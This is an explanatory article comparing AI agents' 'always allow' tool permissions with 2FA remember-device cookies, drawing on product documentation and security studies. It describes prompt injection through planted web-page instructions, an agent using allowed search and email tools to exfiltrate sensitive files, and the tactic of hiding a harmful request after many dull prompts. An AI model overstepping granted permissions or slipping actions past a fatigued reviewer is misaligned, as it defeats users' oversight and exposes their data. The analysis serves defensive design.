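# "Always allow" permissions for AI agents and 2FA remember-device cookies: is the bypass risk the same?

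## How a single approval becomes a standing permission

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity on top of a password, most often a short code. Some websites let a user who has just typed the code tick a box to skip it on later logins from the same browser. AI agents, programs that let a language model act on a computer on someone's behalf, have a similar shortcut. Many wait for the user's approval before they run a command or change a file, and the user can answer "always allow" to not be asked that question again. Both shortcuts depend on a remembered approval, a stored record of one past confirmation that lets later requests skip the check.

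Security researchers have studied remember-device cookies and know a good deal about how attackers get around them. "Always allow" permissions for agents carry only part of that risk. Both remove a later check, but the login check fails when the wrong person presents a stolen or forged cookie. An agent permission can fail even if nobody has touched the copy saved on the user's machine, because an action it allows next month may be nothing like the one the user looked at.

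### The second factor and the box that skips it

Attackers collect passwords through fake login pages and data breaches, and 2FA makes a leaked password insufficient on its own. *Simple But Not Secure* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual second factor as a one-time code that the website checks after the password. The user gets the code from an authenticator app, a text message, a phone call, a hardware token or an email. The paper also cites Google, which switched 2FA on for 150 million accounts in 2021 and reported about half as many account thefts afterwards.

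The code costs the user some time at every login. That is why some sites (about one in five of the 2FA sites that Wang and colleagues found) offer to "remember this device". The option usually relies on a cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser and that the browser sends back with later requests to the same site. Take a user who logs in to an online shop, logs out, and returns a week later:

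1. On the first visit the user enters a username and password, and the shop asks for a code.
2. The user types the code and ticks "remember this device".
3. The shop sends the browser a cookie that marks it as trusted. This is the remember-device cookie.
4. A week later the user enters the username and password again, and the browser attaches the cookie to the login request.
5. The shop's server finds the cookie, treats the device as trusted and lets the user in without a code.

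Step four still requires the password. Someone who copies only the remember-device cookie cannot log in, so Wang and colleagues assume in their attack model that the attacker already has the victim's password.

Akamai, which sells login services to websites, says its system treats a trusted device as one user in one browser on one machine. A person who ticks the box in Chrome has to enter a code again in Firefox on the same laptop, because browsers do not share cookies. A second person who logs in through the first person's Chrome also has to enter a code. The trust ends when the user clears the browser's cookies, or closes the window if it was a private one.

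The website can also refuse to accept the cookie. Browsers have no standard for this feature, and *Remember this Device, Doesn’t?!?*, a post on a browser engineer's blog, text/plain, lists reasons why sites ignore a token they issued: the visitor seems to be in a different place, the browser's language has changed, the user has changed another security setting, or a time limit (often undocumented) has run out. Microsoft lets administrators of its business accounts set that limit anywhere from 1 to 365 days. Some sites also compare the visitor's internet address, or a "fingerprint" of browser and device characteristics, with those from earlier visits.

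### The other cookie

News stories about criminals who "beat 2FA with stolen cookies" are usually about session cookies, not remember-device cookies. After a successful login, the website gives the browser a session cookie, which keeps the user logged in from one page to the next. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the underlying idea as a secret that the user's software and the service share so that the user can continue without repeatedly presenting credentials. Whoever holds a session cookie needs neither the password nor the second factor, because the login is already complete.

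*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes the typical theft. A user installs malware by mistake, the malware copies session cookies from the browser and sends them to the attacker's server, and the attacker uses the access or sells it. Google calls cookies "bearer tokens" because websites accept them from whoever holds them. Chrome counters this by tying the session to a secret key in the computer's security chip. The browser must prove that it holds the key each time it needs a fresh, short-lived cookie, so a copy on another machine soon stops working. This is an example of binding, which means tying a stored record to something (here, a device) so that the record fails when that thing changes. Google Workspace has had this protection on by default for its users in Chrome on Windows since May 2026.

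People mix up the two cookies partly because login screens put similar-sounding offers side by side. At Microsoft, "stay signed in" sets a cookie that remembers both factors, while "don't ask again for X days" sets a separate cookie for the second factor. Auth0, another login provider, likewise has one setting for whether a browser may skip the second factor and a separate session cookie that identifies the user. The remember-device cookie is more like "always allow" because it also stores the result of one check and leaves the rest of the procedure in place.

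### Agents and tool calls

An agent can use the same kind of model as a chatbot, but it can take actions as well as return text. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) mentions running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), changing code, using online services and browsing the web. The agent does each of these through a tool call, a single request that names a software tool and supplies arguments, such as which file to read or whom to email. The model only writes the request. An ordinary program carries it out, and that program can wait until the user has answered a question before doing so.

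Many tools come from outside the agent product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to other systems, which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares to USB-C. A company with a database or a calendar service sets up an MCP server, and any agent product that supports the standard can fetch the server's list of tools and call them. In an example from the specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call to the tool `get_weather` has one argument, the location "New York", and the server returns a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies. A call that sends an email or deletes a customer record also consists of a tool name and arguments.

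The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the user the arguments before the call runs. It leaves the design of the approval prompt to each product. It also allows a server to change its list of tools over time.

Agents read a lot of material that their users did not write, including web pages, emails and other people's code. Prompt injection is text in such material that steers an agent to act against its user's wishes. For example, an instruction in a web page might tell the agent to send a private file to a stranger. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* cites prompt injection as a reason for caution about giving its coding agent, Codex, any network access.

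### One permission prompt, followed through

A permission prompt is a request for the user's approval before an agent product runs a tool call. Wang, Li and Tian found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined, as of April 2026. Anthropic documents the prompt in its coding agent, Claude Code, in enough detail to follow one from start to finish. The details below are as of October 2026.

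Suppose the agent has changed some code and needs to run the project's tests. It requests the shell command `npm test` (npm is a standard tool for JavaScript projects). Claude Code pauses and shows the command, a short description ("Run the test suite"), and four options. The user can say yes, say yes and "don't ask again" (which covers `npm test *`), approve the command and switch the session to auto mode, or refuse. In auto mode, a model reviews each action and decides whether it may run, mostly without asking the user.

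If the user picks the plain yes, the command runs once, and the same request later in the day brings up the same prompt.

If the user picks "don't ask again", Claude Code runs the command and adds the line `Bash(npm test *)` to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the top folder of the project's repository. Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. This always-allow rule applies to every future session in that repository, including sessions that start in a subfolder, until somebody removes it.

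When the agent next requests a shell command, Claude Code compares the command's text with its saved rules. It checks first for rules that forbid the command, then for rules that require a prompt, then for rules that allow it, and applies the first match. The star stands for any text, so `npm test` and `npm test` followed by any options both run without a prompt. `npm install` matches no rule, so it triggers a new prompt. If the agent chains several commands together, Claude Code checks each one separately, so a rule allowing a harmless command does not also allow a harmful one chained to it. If a user permanently approves `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` only reads information and never needed approval.

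These rules are checked by comparing text. `npm test` runs whatever script the project currently lists as its tests, so a rule allowing it still applies if somebody rewrites that script. Wildcards can also match more than a user might expect. Anthropic warns about commands that run other commands. For example, a rule for `devbox run *` covers anything that comes after "run", including a command that deletes files.

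People choose "always allow" mostly because the prompts keep coming. Wang, Li and Tian point out that one instruction, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of prompts for file changes, shell commands and calls to online services, each of which interrupts the developer's other work. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts. An always-allow rule reduces the number of prompts but widens the set of actions that nobody reviews.

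### How long "always" lasts and how much it covers

The scope of a remembered approval is the set of later requests it covers. Approvals with similar wording can have quite different scopes in different products, and sometimes within one product. In Claude Code, a "don't ask again" for a shell command lasts indefinitely and covers the repository, while an approval to change files ends with the session.

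When a user adds a command to the allowed list, Codex writes the rule to a file in the user's home folder, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, and later runs can skip the prompt. OpenAI still described it this way in May 2026, and added that Codex loads rules stored inside a project only if the user has marked the project as trusted. A rule in the home folder applies across the user's projects. If a developer permanently allows a command in a hobby project, Codex will not ask about it again in a work project on the same computer, whereas Claude Code will.

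An allow rule also means something slightly different in Codex. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, where the operating system blocks network access and writing outside the project folder. Many actions inside the sandbox need no approval, and an allow rule lets a command run outside it. Codex splits the command into a list of words and checks whether the list begins with the words in the rule. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, matches `gh pr view 7888` but not a command with an option between `pr` and `view`.

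Vibe Code, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, lets users choose in the prompt how long an approval lasts. In late 2026, Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* listed four options: allow once, allow for the rest of the session, always allow, and deny.

Scope also has a breadth. Claude Code's rules show the range, from everything on a server down to a single folder or web address:

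| Always-allow rule in Claude Code | Tool calls that run without a prompt |
|---|---|
| `mcp__puppeteer__*` | Every tool on the MCP server named "puppeteer" |
| `mcp__puppeteer__puppeteer_navigate` | One tool on that server, whatever its arguments |
| `Bash(npm test *)` | Shell commands that begin with `npm test` |
| `Edit(/docs/**)` | Changes to files in the project's `docs` folder |
| `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | Page requests to one web domain |

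The user writes some of these rules by hand, since a prompt for a file change never saves a permanent one. The code editor Zed lets the user choose in the prompt how broad the permission is. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, as of March 2026, the user can allow a call once, always allow the tool, or allow only inputs that fit a pattern. Zed compares the pattern with the command for the terminal, the path for a file change, and the address for a web request.

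For MCP tools, however, Zed offers lasting approval only for the whole tool. Claude Code's saved rules for MCP tools can likewise specify only the tool's name, and it skips any rule that adds a condition on the arguments. This hardly matters for a weather tool, where a lasting approval for New York also covers every other city, but a lasting approval for an email tool covers every recipient and attachment. The limit comes from the products, not from MCP, which passes the arguments along where the products can read them. Docker's agent software, for example, accepts rules with conditions on argument values, according to Docker's *Permissions*, so a user can allow a file-editing tool in only one folder.

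Products also differ in how they handle conflicting rules. A user might allow all `git` commands but want a prompt before `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. Claude Code, Codex and Zed apply the stricter rule and show the prompt. Docker's software checks the allow rules before the ask rules, so the push goes ahead without a prompt.

"Always" has exceptions. Even if the user has set a tool to "always", Vibe Code asks before touching `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, unless the user has listed that path as allowed. Claude Code leaves out the permanent option when the prompt cannot show everything the option would allow. Codex requires approval for any MCP tool call that the tool's description labels as destructive. The server's operator writes that label, so this last exception depends on the label being accurate. The MCP specification requires products to treat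 such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

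## Where the two mechanisms match and where they differ

A remember-device cookie and an always-allow rule both record an earlier approval. They differ in what the original check tested, what the record is evidence of, who can use it, what it covers and when it ends.

| | Remember-device cookie | Always-allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the check tested | Whether the person logging in controls the second factor | Whether the user accepts one tool call |
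| What the record is evidence of | This browser once passed the second-factor check | The user once accepted a call like this |
| Who can use it | Anyone who has both the cookie and the password | The agent, whatever led it to make the call |
| What it covers | The second factor for one user, in one browser, at one site | Every later tool call that matches the rule |
| When it ends | At a time limit, or when the user clears it or the site rejects it | Often only when somebody deletes the rule |

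### A fact about a person, a judgement about an action

Websites use login checks to identify their users. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical guidance on logins, describes the result as reasonable assurance that the person using the service today is the same person who used it before. A server can check whether a one-time code is correct.

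A permission prompt asks the user to judge whether an action is acceptable, and no server can look up the answer. Sensible people may disagree about it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used language models to play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They sorted 125 agent actions, such as installing a software package or deploying code to a test server. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Role-playing models are a poor guide to how much real users disagree, but real users plausibly also differ in how much risk they will accept.

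A remember-device cookie is evidence that a certain browser passed a certain check, and next week's login involves the same check for the same browser and account. An always-allow rule is evidence about one tool call, so its relevance to the next call depends on how alike the two calls are. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats security as a relation between an action and its context. It gives the example of a database query that is a routine stock check when one person starts it and unauthorised access when another does. An always-allow rule keeps a description of the action but drops most of the context.

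In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found two that turn a user's choices into lasting policy with no way to prevent or reverse the change. They object that such systems assume a "one-time decision extrapolates to all future circumstances".

Even for logins, NIST's *Session Management*, a chapter of the same guidelines, forbids sites to accept a "remember my browser" cookie in place of authentication, with one exception. On a service that requires two factors, a user whose session has timed out from inactivity may log back in with only a password or a biometric check, as long as the browser still holds the session secret and the overall time limit has not run out. Temoshok and colleagues recommend limits of one hour of inactivity and 24 hours overall. Commercial practice is much looser. Microsoft, for example,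 allows up to 365 days.

### An agent has nothing to steal

In Wang and colleagues' attack model, the attacker is an outsider who already has the victim's password but needs a working remember-device cookie to skip the second factor. The attacker might copy a cookie with a malicious browser extension, or forge one if the website made its value easy to guess.

An agent can use a validly granted permission it already holds to go beyond the risk its user meant to accept. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) calls this "implicit privilege escalation." Its threat model excludes hacked operating systems and malicious tool servers because the problem arises without them.

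In their example, a user asks an agent to reply to a product inquiry. The agent wants to search the sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always allow" for the search tool. Later in the task, the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home folder, finds sensitive files, and sends them out with an email tool that the user has also allowed. The product shows no prompt because both tools are permitted. Both later calls are boundary crossings, meaning tool calls that go beyond what the user meant to approve.

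An attacker may have caused this by planting an instruction in something the agent read, or the agent may have guessed wrong about where prices are kept. Either way, it is overreach, an action outside the task the user gave the agent. Most of the 15 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey that state a threat model treat the agent as well-meaning but fallible.

Computer scientists have an old name for a program that misuses authority it legitimately holds: a confused deputy. The name comes from a short paper of 1988. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

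1. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own folder. Staff therefore gave it a licence to write to any file in that folder.
2. The company's billing records were in the same folder.
3. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file.
4. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information.

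Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Nobody stole a password or forged anything. His observation that the code for writing debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence also applies well to agents.

An always-allow rule can do the same to an agent. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction to email a file to a stranger, and the agent tries to follow it. Without a rule, the user gets a prompt showing an unfamiliar address. With a rule for the email tool, the user's earlier approval covers the new address, and the email goes out without a prompt. In one respect the agent is riskier than the compiler, because it can choose a wrong target on its own, while the compiler needed a customer to name the wrong file.

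Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one on. For an agent, the equivalent would be permission to send email to a specific recipient.

Web logins also have a confused deputy problem, called cross-site request forgery. A browser can attach a session cookie to a request triggered by another site's page, so a malicious page may get a logged-in browser to submit a form without anyone copying the cookie. As a defence, NIST requires websites to check submitted data for a session identifier. The remember-device cookie is a narrower case because it matters only at login, when the website still requires the password.

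### The same tool in a different setting

Always-allow rules usually match a tool's name or the first words of a command. Li and colleagues conclude that "tool identity is a poor proxy for security risk". For example, the same file tool may both list and delete folders. Limiting a rule to one project does not necessarily confine tools from MCP servers to that project's files. The rule applies only while the agent is working in that project, but a tool it calls can still reach files elsewhere.

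In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) show how a limit can disappear even when every component works properly. A user permits an agent to email one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. But the system then issues a credential that specifies only that the agent may send mail. Because the credential is genuine, the mail service would also accept a message to Bob. With an always-allow rule for an email tool, the limit is lost earlier, when the user clicks "Always allow."

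The theory of contextual integrity, developed in large part by Helen Nissenbaum, helps to describe what gets lost. It judges privacy by whether information moves in a way that suits the setting. In an example from *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would mind the same doctor selling the same records to a marketing company.

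*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) puts parts of the theory into formal logic. Ordinary access control is roughly about who may open what. The paper's rules also take account of whom the information is about, how it travels, and what the parties did before or must do afterwards. The logic can express privacy requirements from several US laws, including HIPAA, the law on health records.

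*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters that describe a flow of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which it passes. All five have to fit the setting. If a user approves an email that sends a brochure to a customer who asked for it, and ticks "always allow" for the email tool, the resulting rule more or less fixes only the sender. The next email may send somebody's medical details to a stranger, without anyone having requested them, and the rule would still allow it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which an agent may need to pass on to arrange a delivery but should not include in a product-support request.

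Contextual integrity covers only flows of information, so it does not apply to deleting a folder. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a broader test, under which an action is secure only if it serves an approved objective, fits the task, follows an instruction from a trusted source, and respects the limits on data.

For many tools, though, the context hardly matters, and Zhou and Zhang themselves argue for reusing approvals. They see no need to ask again about a call that stays within the scope of a decision the user has already made, since several calls may carry out one decision. Their argument supports rules with narrower scopes rather than a prompt for every call.

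### How an approval goes stale

A remember-device cookie usually has an expiry date, and the website can revoke it sooner. If a service detects signs of fraud during a session, NIST recommends that it make the user log in again, end the session, or alert its staff.

Agent permissions often have no expiry date. Only six of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. When the two researchers tried commercial products in May and June 2026, they found no way within the Claude Cowork app, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder. A new session started without the access, but an old session still had it when they reopened it.

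An approval's age is only a rough guide to whether it still holds, though. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which hands the job to two helper agents. Each helper buys one item, as its limit allows, and the user ends up with two. A retry can have the same result if the first order went through but the confirmation never arrived. In both cases the permission is genuine and minutes old. A tool can also start forwarding data to an outside company while its name and arguments stay the same, so a rule saved before the change still matches.

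Users also change their minds. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that people become significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake. A user who would now refuse a permission may still have an "always allow" rule from before the mistake.

### How much risk a rule adds

We can calculate what a user gives up by choosing "always allow". Suppose a rule covers *n* later tool calls and a share *p* of them is harmful. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of harmful calls that the user would approve if asked.

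- With a prompt for every call, *n·p·m* harmful calls run.
- With the rule, all *n·p* harmful calls run.
- The rule therefore adds *n·p·(1 − m)*.

In this example, one of 1,000 covered calls is harmful. These numbers and both miss rates in the table are illustrative assumptions.

| Assumed miss rate | Harmful calls that run with prompts | Harmful calls that run with the rule | Added by the rule | Prompts answered per harmful call stopped |
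|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

These are averages over many users. For one user, if harmful calls occur independently, the chance that at least one runs is about 63% with the rule. With prompts, it is 28% for the careful reviewer and 59% for the careless one. The rule therefore takes a good deal of protection away from a careful user, but little from one who approves nearly everything. At five seconds a prompt, the careful user spends about two hours on prompts for each harmful call stopped, and the careless user about 14 hours.

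The formula for the cookie needs one more term because the cookie helps only impostors who have a usable copy. Let *n* be the number of login attempts with the right password, *p* the share that come from impostors, *m* the share of impostors who would get past the second factor anyway, and *s* the share of impostors who have a usable copy of the cookie. Remembering devices then adds *n·p·s·(1 − m)* successful break-ins. If one impostor in a hundred had a copy (another assumed number), the added risk would be a hundredth of what the formula without *s* gives. Weak cookies increase the risk by raising *s*. For an always-allow rule, *s* is 1 because every harmful call that matches the rule already has the permission it needs.

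So far each harmful call has counted the same, which is unrealistic. Suppose one covered call in 1,000 overwrites a file that costs $20 to restore, and one in 100,000 wipes a database at a cost of $100,000. Over 1,000 calls, the expected loss under the rule is $20 from files and $1,000 from databases. The database accident is a hundred times rarer but makes up 98% of the loss. A user who watched the agent for a month would probably see an overwritten file or two and conclude that the rule was fairly safe.

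The weight given to each kind of error can determine the whole policy. Turan counted approving an action that should never run as 50 times worse than an unnecessary prompt. With that ratio, the lowest-penalty policy for his automated filter, on a set of deliberately hard cases, was to send nearly everything to a human. He notes that a less extreme ratio would have changed the result.

That result assumes a human who never tires, and the formula treats *m* as fixed, but *m* may rise with the number of prompts. Turan also simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of prompts, called the capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, asking about every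 action let 39% through, while the best policy asked about 72% and let 22% through. Turan chose the fatigue curve himself rather than measuring it in people, and he acknowledges that the pattern follows from that choice. An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by hiding one harmful request after a long run of dull ones.

If real reviewers behave at all like this, a rule for harmless calls can make the user safer. Suppose a user who is prompted for everything grows tired and misses 90% of harmful calls, but misses only a third of those that still prompt once a rule allows the routine ones. Harmful routine calls now always run, whereas the user previously refused one in ten, but the user catches far more of the others. The rule reduces the total number of harmful calls that run unless the routine calls include more than about 5.7 times as many harmful ones as the rest. If fatigue had raised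 the miss rate only to 40%, the rule would reduce the total only if the routine calls included less than about a ninth as many harmful ones as the rest. Whether to save a rule therefore depends heavily on how much attention it frees, which most users have no way of knowing.

### Logins are not uniform either

Agent actions differ from one another, and so do the actions that a single login allows. One login to a shop gives access to the order history, the delivery address, the stored payment card and perhaps the page for changing the password, so a thief who gets past the second factor can reach all of these.

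Websites deal with this by asking users to authenticate again before a sensitive step, which is called step-up authentication. Temoshok and colleagues define three levels of assurance for logins and describe step-up authentication as a way to raise a session to a higher level when the service requires it. They recommend requiring a new login after at most 30 days at the lowest level, 24 hours at the middle one, and 12 hours at the highest. *IA-11*, a guide to a related NIST control by the security vendor UpGuard, suggests triggering a new check for events such as a change of role, a change to a password or other credential, and the use of privileged functions.

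Agent products also ask for confirmation in special cases, even when the user has already allowed the tool. Vibe Code, for example, does this before it touches a file that may contain passwords. Both mechanisms use a general permission for routine actions and require fresh confirmation for certain steps, so they differ partly in degree.

A step-up check establishes only who is present. That is usually enough when a person is clicking the buttons, because a customer who enters a code to confirm a transfer normally wants the transfer. An exception is a customer whom a fraudster has talked into paying, who will also pass every identity check. With an agent, the account owner's identity can be beyond doubt even though the owner never wanted the action. NIST makes a similar distinction for access tokens, which let an application use a service on someone's behalf. A token may remain valid long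 after the person has left, so a service must not treat it as a sign that the person is present.

Website developers can also decide more easily where to prompt the user, because they built the pages and can list the few that change a password or move money. An agent works out its plan as it goes. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent could prepare a report either by processing the records on the user's own machine or by sending them to an outside analysis service. The request is the same in both cases, and one shell tool might be enough for either plan. The product can recognise the sensitive step only from the arguments of the tool call, and sometimes only from what the agent read before making it.

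## Attack tests on remember-device cookies

The simplest way to test a remember-device cookie is to copy it to another computer and try to log in. Wang and colleagues ran this test on popular websites, using a procedure they call SE2FA, and published the results in November 2024.

The researchers started from the 10,000 most popular websites, found 910 with 2FA, and could examine 407 of them. On most of the others, they could not open an account or switch 2FA on, and 62 used another company's login. Of the 407 sites, 180 offered to remember the device.

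### Moving the cookie to a second machine

The researchers opened two accounts on each site, one for a "victim" and one for an "attacker". The victim used Chrome on a Windows 10 laptop. The attacker used Firefox on a Windows 11 laptop in a different place, with a different internet address and a different browser fingerprint. The main test had four steps:

1. The researchers logged in as the victim, passed the second factor, chose to be remembered, and logged out.
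2. They copied the victim's cookies to the attacker's laptop.
3. On that laptop they entered the victim's username and password.
4. If the site asked for a code, it was checking something besides the cookie. If it let them in, the cookie was enough.

Copied cookies were enough to skip 2FA on 93 of the 180 sites (52%). The team then identified the cookies responsible and got in again by copying only those. The other 87 sites used other signals, such as a browser fingerprint or IP address, alongside or instead of cookies. The most popular sites were more likely to combine several signals.

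The test login came from a new browser, computer, address and location all at once, which is rare for a legitimate login. Just over half of the sites still skipped the code. The weakness also extends beyond the 93 sites. Wang and colleagues list 28 others that rely on a login from one of them, and half of those 28 depend on a single provider whose cookie lasts 400 days.

The attacker in this test already has the password but still needs to get the cookie. A malicious browser extension can read every cookie in the browser, which is why Wang and colleagues call the cookie-only design "inherently insecure". That seems a little harsh, because an extension that can read the remember-device cookie can usually also read the session cookie, which works without the password. The remember-device cookie is worth stealing mainly because it survives a logout and tends to last longer.

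The study also does not show how often criminals take over accounts this way, because the researchers attacked only their own test accounts. They showed that a copied cookie works, but they did not measure the earlier risk formula's *s*, the share of impostors who have one.

### Long lifetimes and weak cookies

An attacker can use a stolen cookie for as long as the site accepts it. The paper says 74 of the 93 sites set lifetimes of 30 days or longer, and a count of its site-by-site tables supports this. It also says 48% of the sites set lifetimes of "less than 30 days", which contradicts the first figure. The 48% is the share at 30 days *or less*, which includes the most common setting, 30 days.

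| Lifetime set in the cookie | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| 7 days or less | 9 |
| 14 to 17 days | 6 |
| 30 days | 30 |
| 45 to 200 days | 14 |
| 365 days | 15 |
| 400 days | 15 |
| Until the browser closes | 3 |
| No cookie lifetime (the site used another kind of browser storage) | 1 |

The text reports 14 sites with a 400-day cookie lifetime, but the tables list 15. Either way, about a third of the sites set a lifetime of a year or more.

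These are the dates written in the cookies, but a website's server can apply a different limit. The server may accept a cookie long after its date has passed, and a thief can change the date on a copy. The table is therefore a rough guide to how long a stolen cookie would work.

Fourteen of the 93 sites left out at least one standard protection. Eight did not tell the browser to send the cookie only over encrypted connections, so somebody on the same network might intercept it. Eleven did not stop scripts on the page from reading the cookie, so an attacker who planted a script on the site could copy it. Five left out both protections, including a search site whose cookie lasted a year.

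Three sites had a worse problem, because the attacker did not need the victim's cookie. One accepted a cookie from the attacker's own account when the attacker logged in to the victim's. The other two used cookie values that an outsider could predict, one of which was just a time stamp. All three sites had both standard protections switched on, but those only make a cookie harder to steal. With a forgeable cookie, *s* is 1, meaning that anyone who has the password can skip the second factor. The cookie resembles an always-allow rule in this respect only at these three sites. Wang and colleagues reported the flaws to the sites, one of which at first called its flaw a "feature" and later fixed it.

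The team also watched the victim's email and phone for warnings, and 45 sites sent one. Twenty-four warnings mentioned only a login from a new device, twelve added the time and place, and one site reset the password automatically. The paper does not give the total number of sites behind this count, so the rate is unknown. One alert warned of a wrong code, presumably from a site that still asked for a code, so the 45 sites are probably not all among the 93.

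### A cookie in place of a security key

An earlier study looked at U2F, a standard for security keys, which are a stronger second factor. A security key is a small device that the user plugs into the computer and touches at login. The website sends a new random challenge each time, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the device, so recording one login doesn't help an attacker with the next.

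In *Please Remember Me*, Patat and Sabt (2020) examined 67 services that supported U2F and found five that let users skip the key on a remembered device. All five used a cookie to remember the device, and each cookie still worked on a different computer, browser and network. The remember-device option therefore let a copyable cookie replace the key's uncopyable secret.

The two researchers also tested whether a user could cancel a cookie, for example after losing a laptop. None of the five services had an easy way to forget a device, so the researchers tried replacing the security key and changing the password.

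| Service | Lifetime set in the cookie | Cancelled by replacing the key? | Cancelled by changing the password? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 years | Yes | No |
| Dropbox | 10 years | No | Yes |
| FastMail | 10 years | No | No |
| Facebook | 2 years | No | No |
| login.gov | 1 month | Yes | No |

A three-year-old Gmail cookie still worked. On Google, even signing the device out in the account's device list did not cancel the cookie. Only login.gov, the US government's login service, enforced the time limit on its server. After a month it rejected the cookie, even when the researchers had changed the date in the browser.

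These results are from 2019 and 2020, and the services may have changed since. Chrome now caps cookie lifetimes at 400 days, so it no longer allows ten-year cookies. The cap may be why so many sites in the later study chose 400 days.

Patat and Sabt also found that a user could have a device remembered without asking. Google and Facebook ticked the remember-device box by default. In one of their tests, the victim logged in on somebody else's computer and left the box empty, but a malicious extension ticked it and copied the resulting cookie. The website could not detect that the user had not agreed. A thief who knew the password and borrowed the security key for a few minutes could also register a computer as trusted and put the key back, and the owner might never notice.

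### Imitating the browser

If a cookie alone is too weak, a site might check the browser's fingerprint, which includes details such as the installed fonts, the screen size and how the machine draws a test image. In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing* (2022), Lin, Ilia and colleagues tested how well this works on 300 popular sites that supported 2FA and ran fingerprinting code. Only 16 used the fingerprint to decide whether a device was familiar, and the rest relied on cookies. The 16 included banks, a credit card company, tax services and trading platforms, where accounts are especially valuable.

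Any page a user visits can collect a browser fingerprint. The researchers built a phishing page that recorded the visitor's fingerprint in the form each target site expected. They then logged in from another computer that imitated the recorded browser, which got them past the extra checks at 10 of the 16 services.

The six services that resisted the attack all checked the internet address too, and accepted only one that the user had used before. Five other services checked the address but still failed, because two accepted any address in the right city and three relied on the address that the visitor's own computer reported, which an attacker could fake.

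A fake login page can record the victim's browser fingerprint during the same visit in which the victim types their password, but it cannot read another site's cookies, because the browser sends each cookie only to the site it belongs to. Malware on the victim's computer can get both the fingerprint and the cookies. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using fingerprints only together with other signals, such as a known address or a specific cookie.

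### Why websites accept the risk

Most people who steal a password do not have the victim's cookies, so the site asks them for a code when they try to log in. Lin and colleagues cite a study of more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts, in which 2FA tied to a device blocked over 94% of the attempts that began with phishing. A site that remembers devices keeps most of that protection. It also spares users frequent prompts, which Wang and colleagues note lead some people to turn 2FA off and rely on a password alone.

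Remembering a device saves surprisingly little time. In *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 37 million login records from two American universities that had made 2FA compulsory. Berkeley let people remember a device for 30 days, but Illinois did not. The average user spent an estimated 15.6 minutes a year on the second factor at Berkeley and 22.7 minutes at Illinois, a difference of about seven minutes.

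Even that gap between the two universities may have other causes. They also differed in how often people had to log in, and Reynolds and colleagues found that session time limits and separate login systems could matter as much as remembered devices. The team also estimated the minutes by multiplying the number of logins by typical times from earlier experiments.

People seem to mind being interrupted by 2FA more than the time it takes. In a survey at Carnegie Mellon University that Patat and Sabt cite, 95% of participants said remembering the device made 2FA more pleasant. Failed attempts probably add to the irritation. More than 5% of 2FA attempts in the university records failed or were never finished. Most errors took about a minute to resolve, but for a fifth of users the next successful login usually came hours or days later.

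This is a decent argument for remembering devices, but a weak one for remembering them for a year. Reynolds and colleagues simulated different periods and found that each extension saved less than the one before. To see roughly why, suppose somebody logs in once a day from one browser, and each check takes 11.8 seconds, the study's figure for approving a notification on a phone. Suppose also that a thief copies the cookie at a random moment and the site never renews it.

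| Cookie lifetime | Checks a year | Time spent on them | Average time a stolen copy still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remembered device | 365 | 72 minutes | – |
| 7 days | 52 | 10 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 2.4 minutes | 15 days |
| 365 days | 1 | 12 seconds | 6 months |

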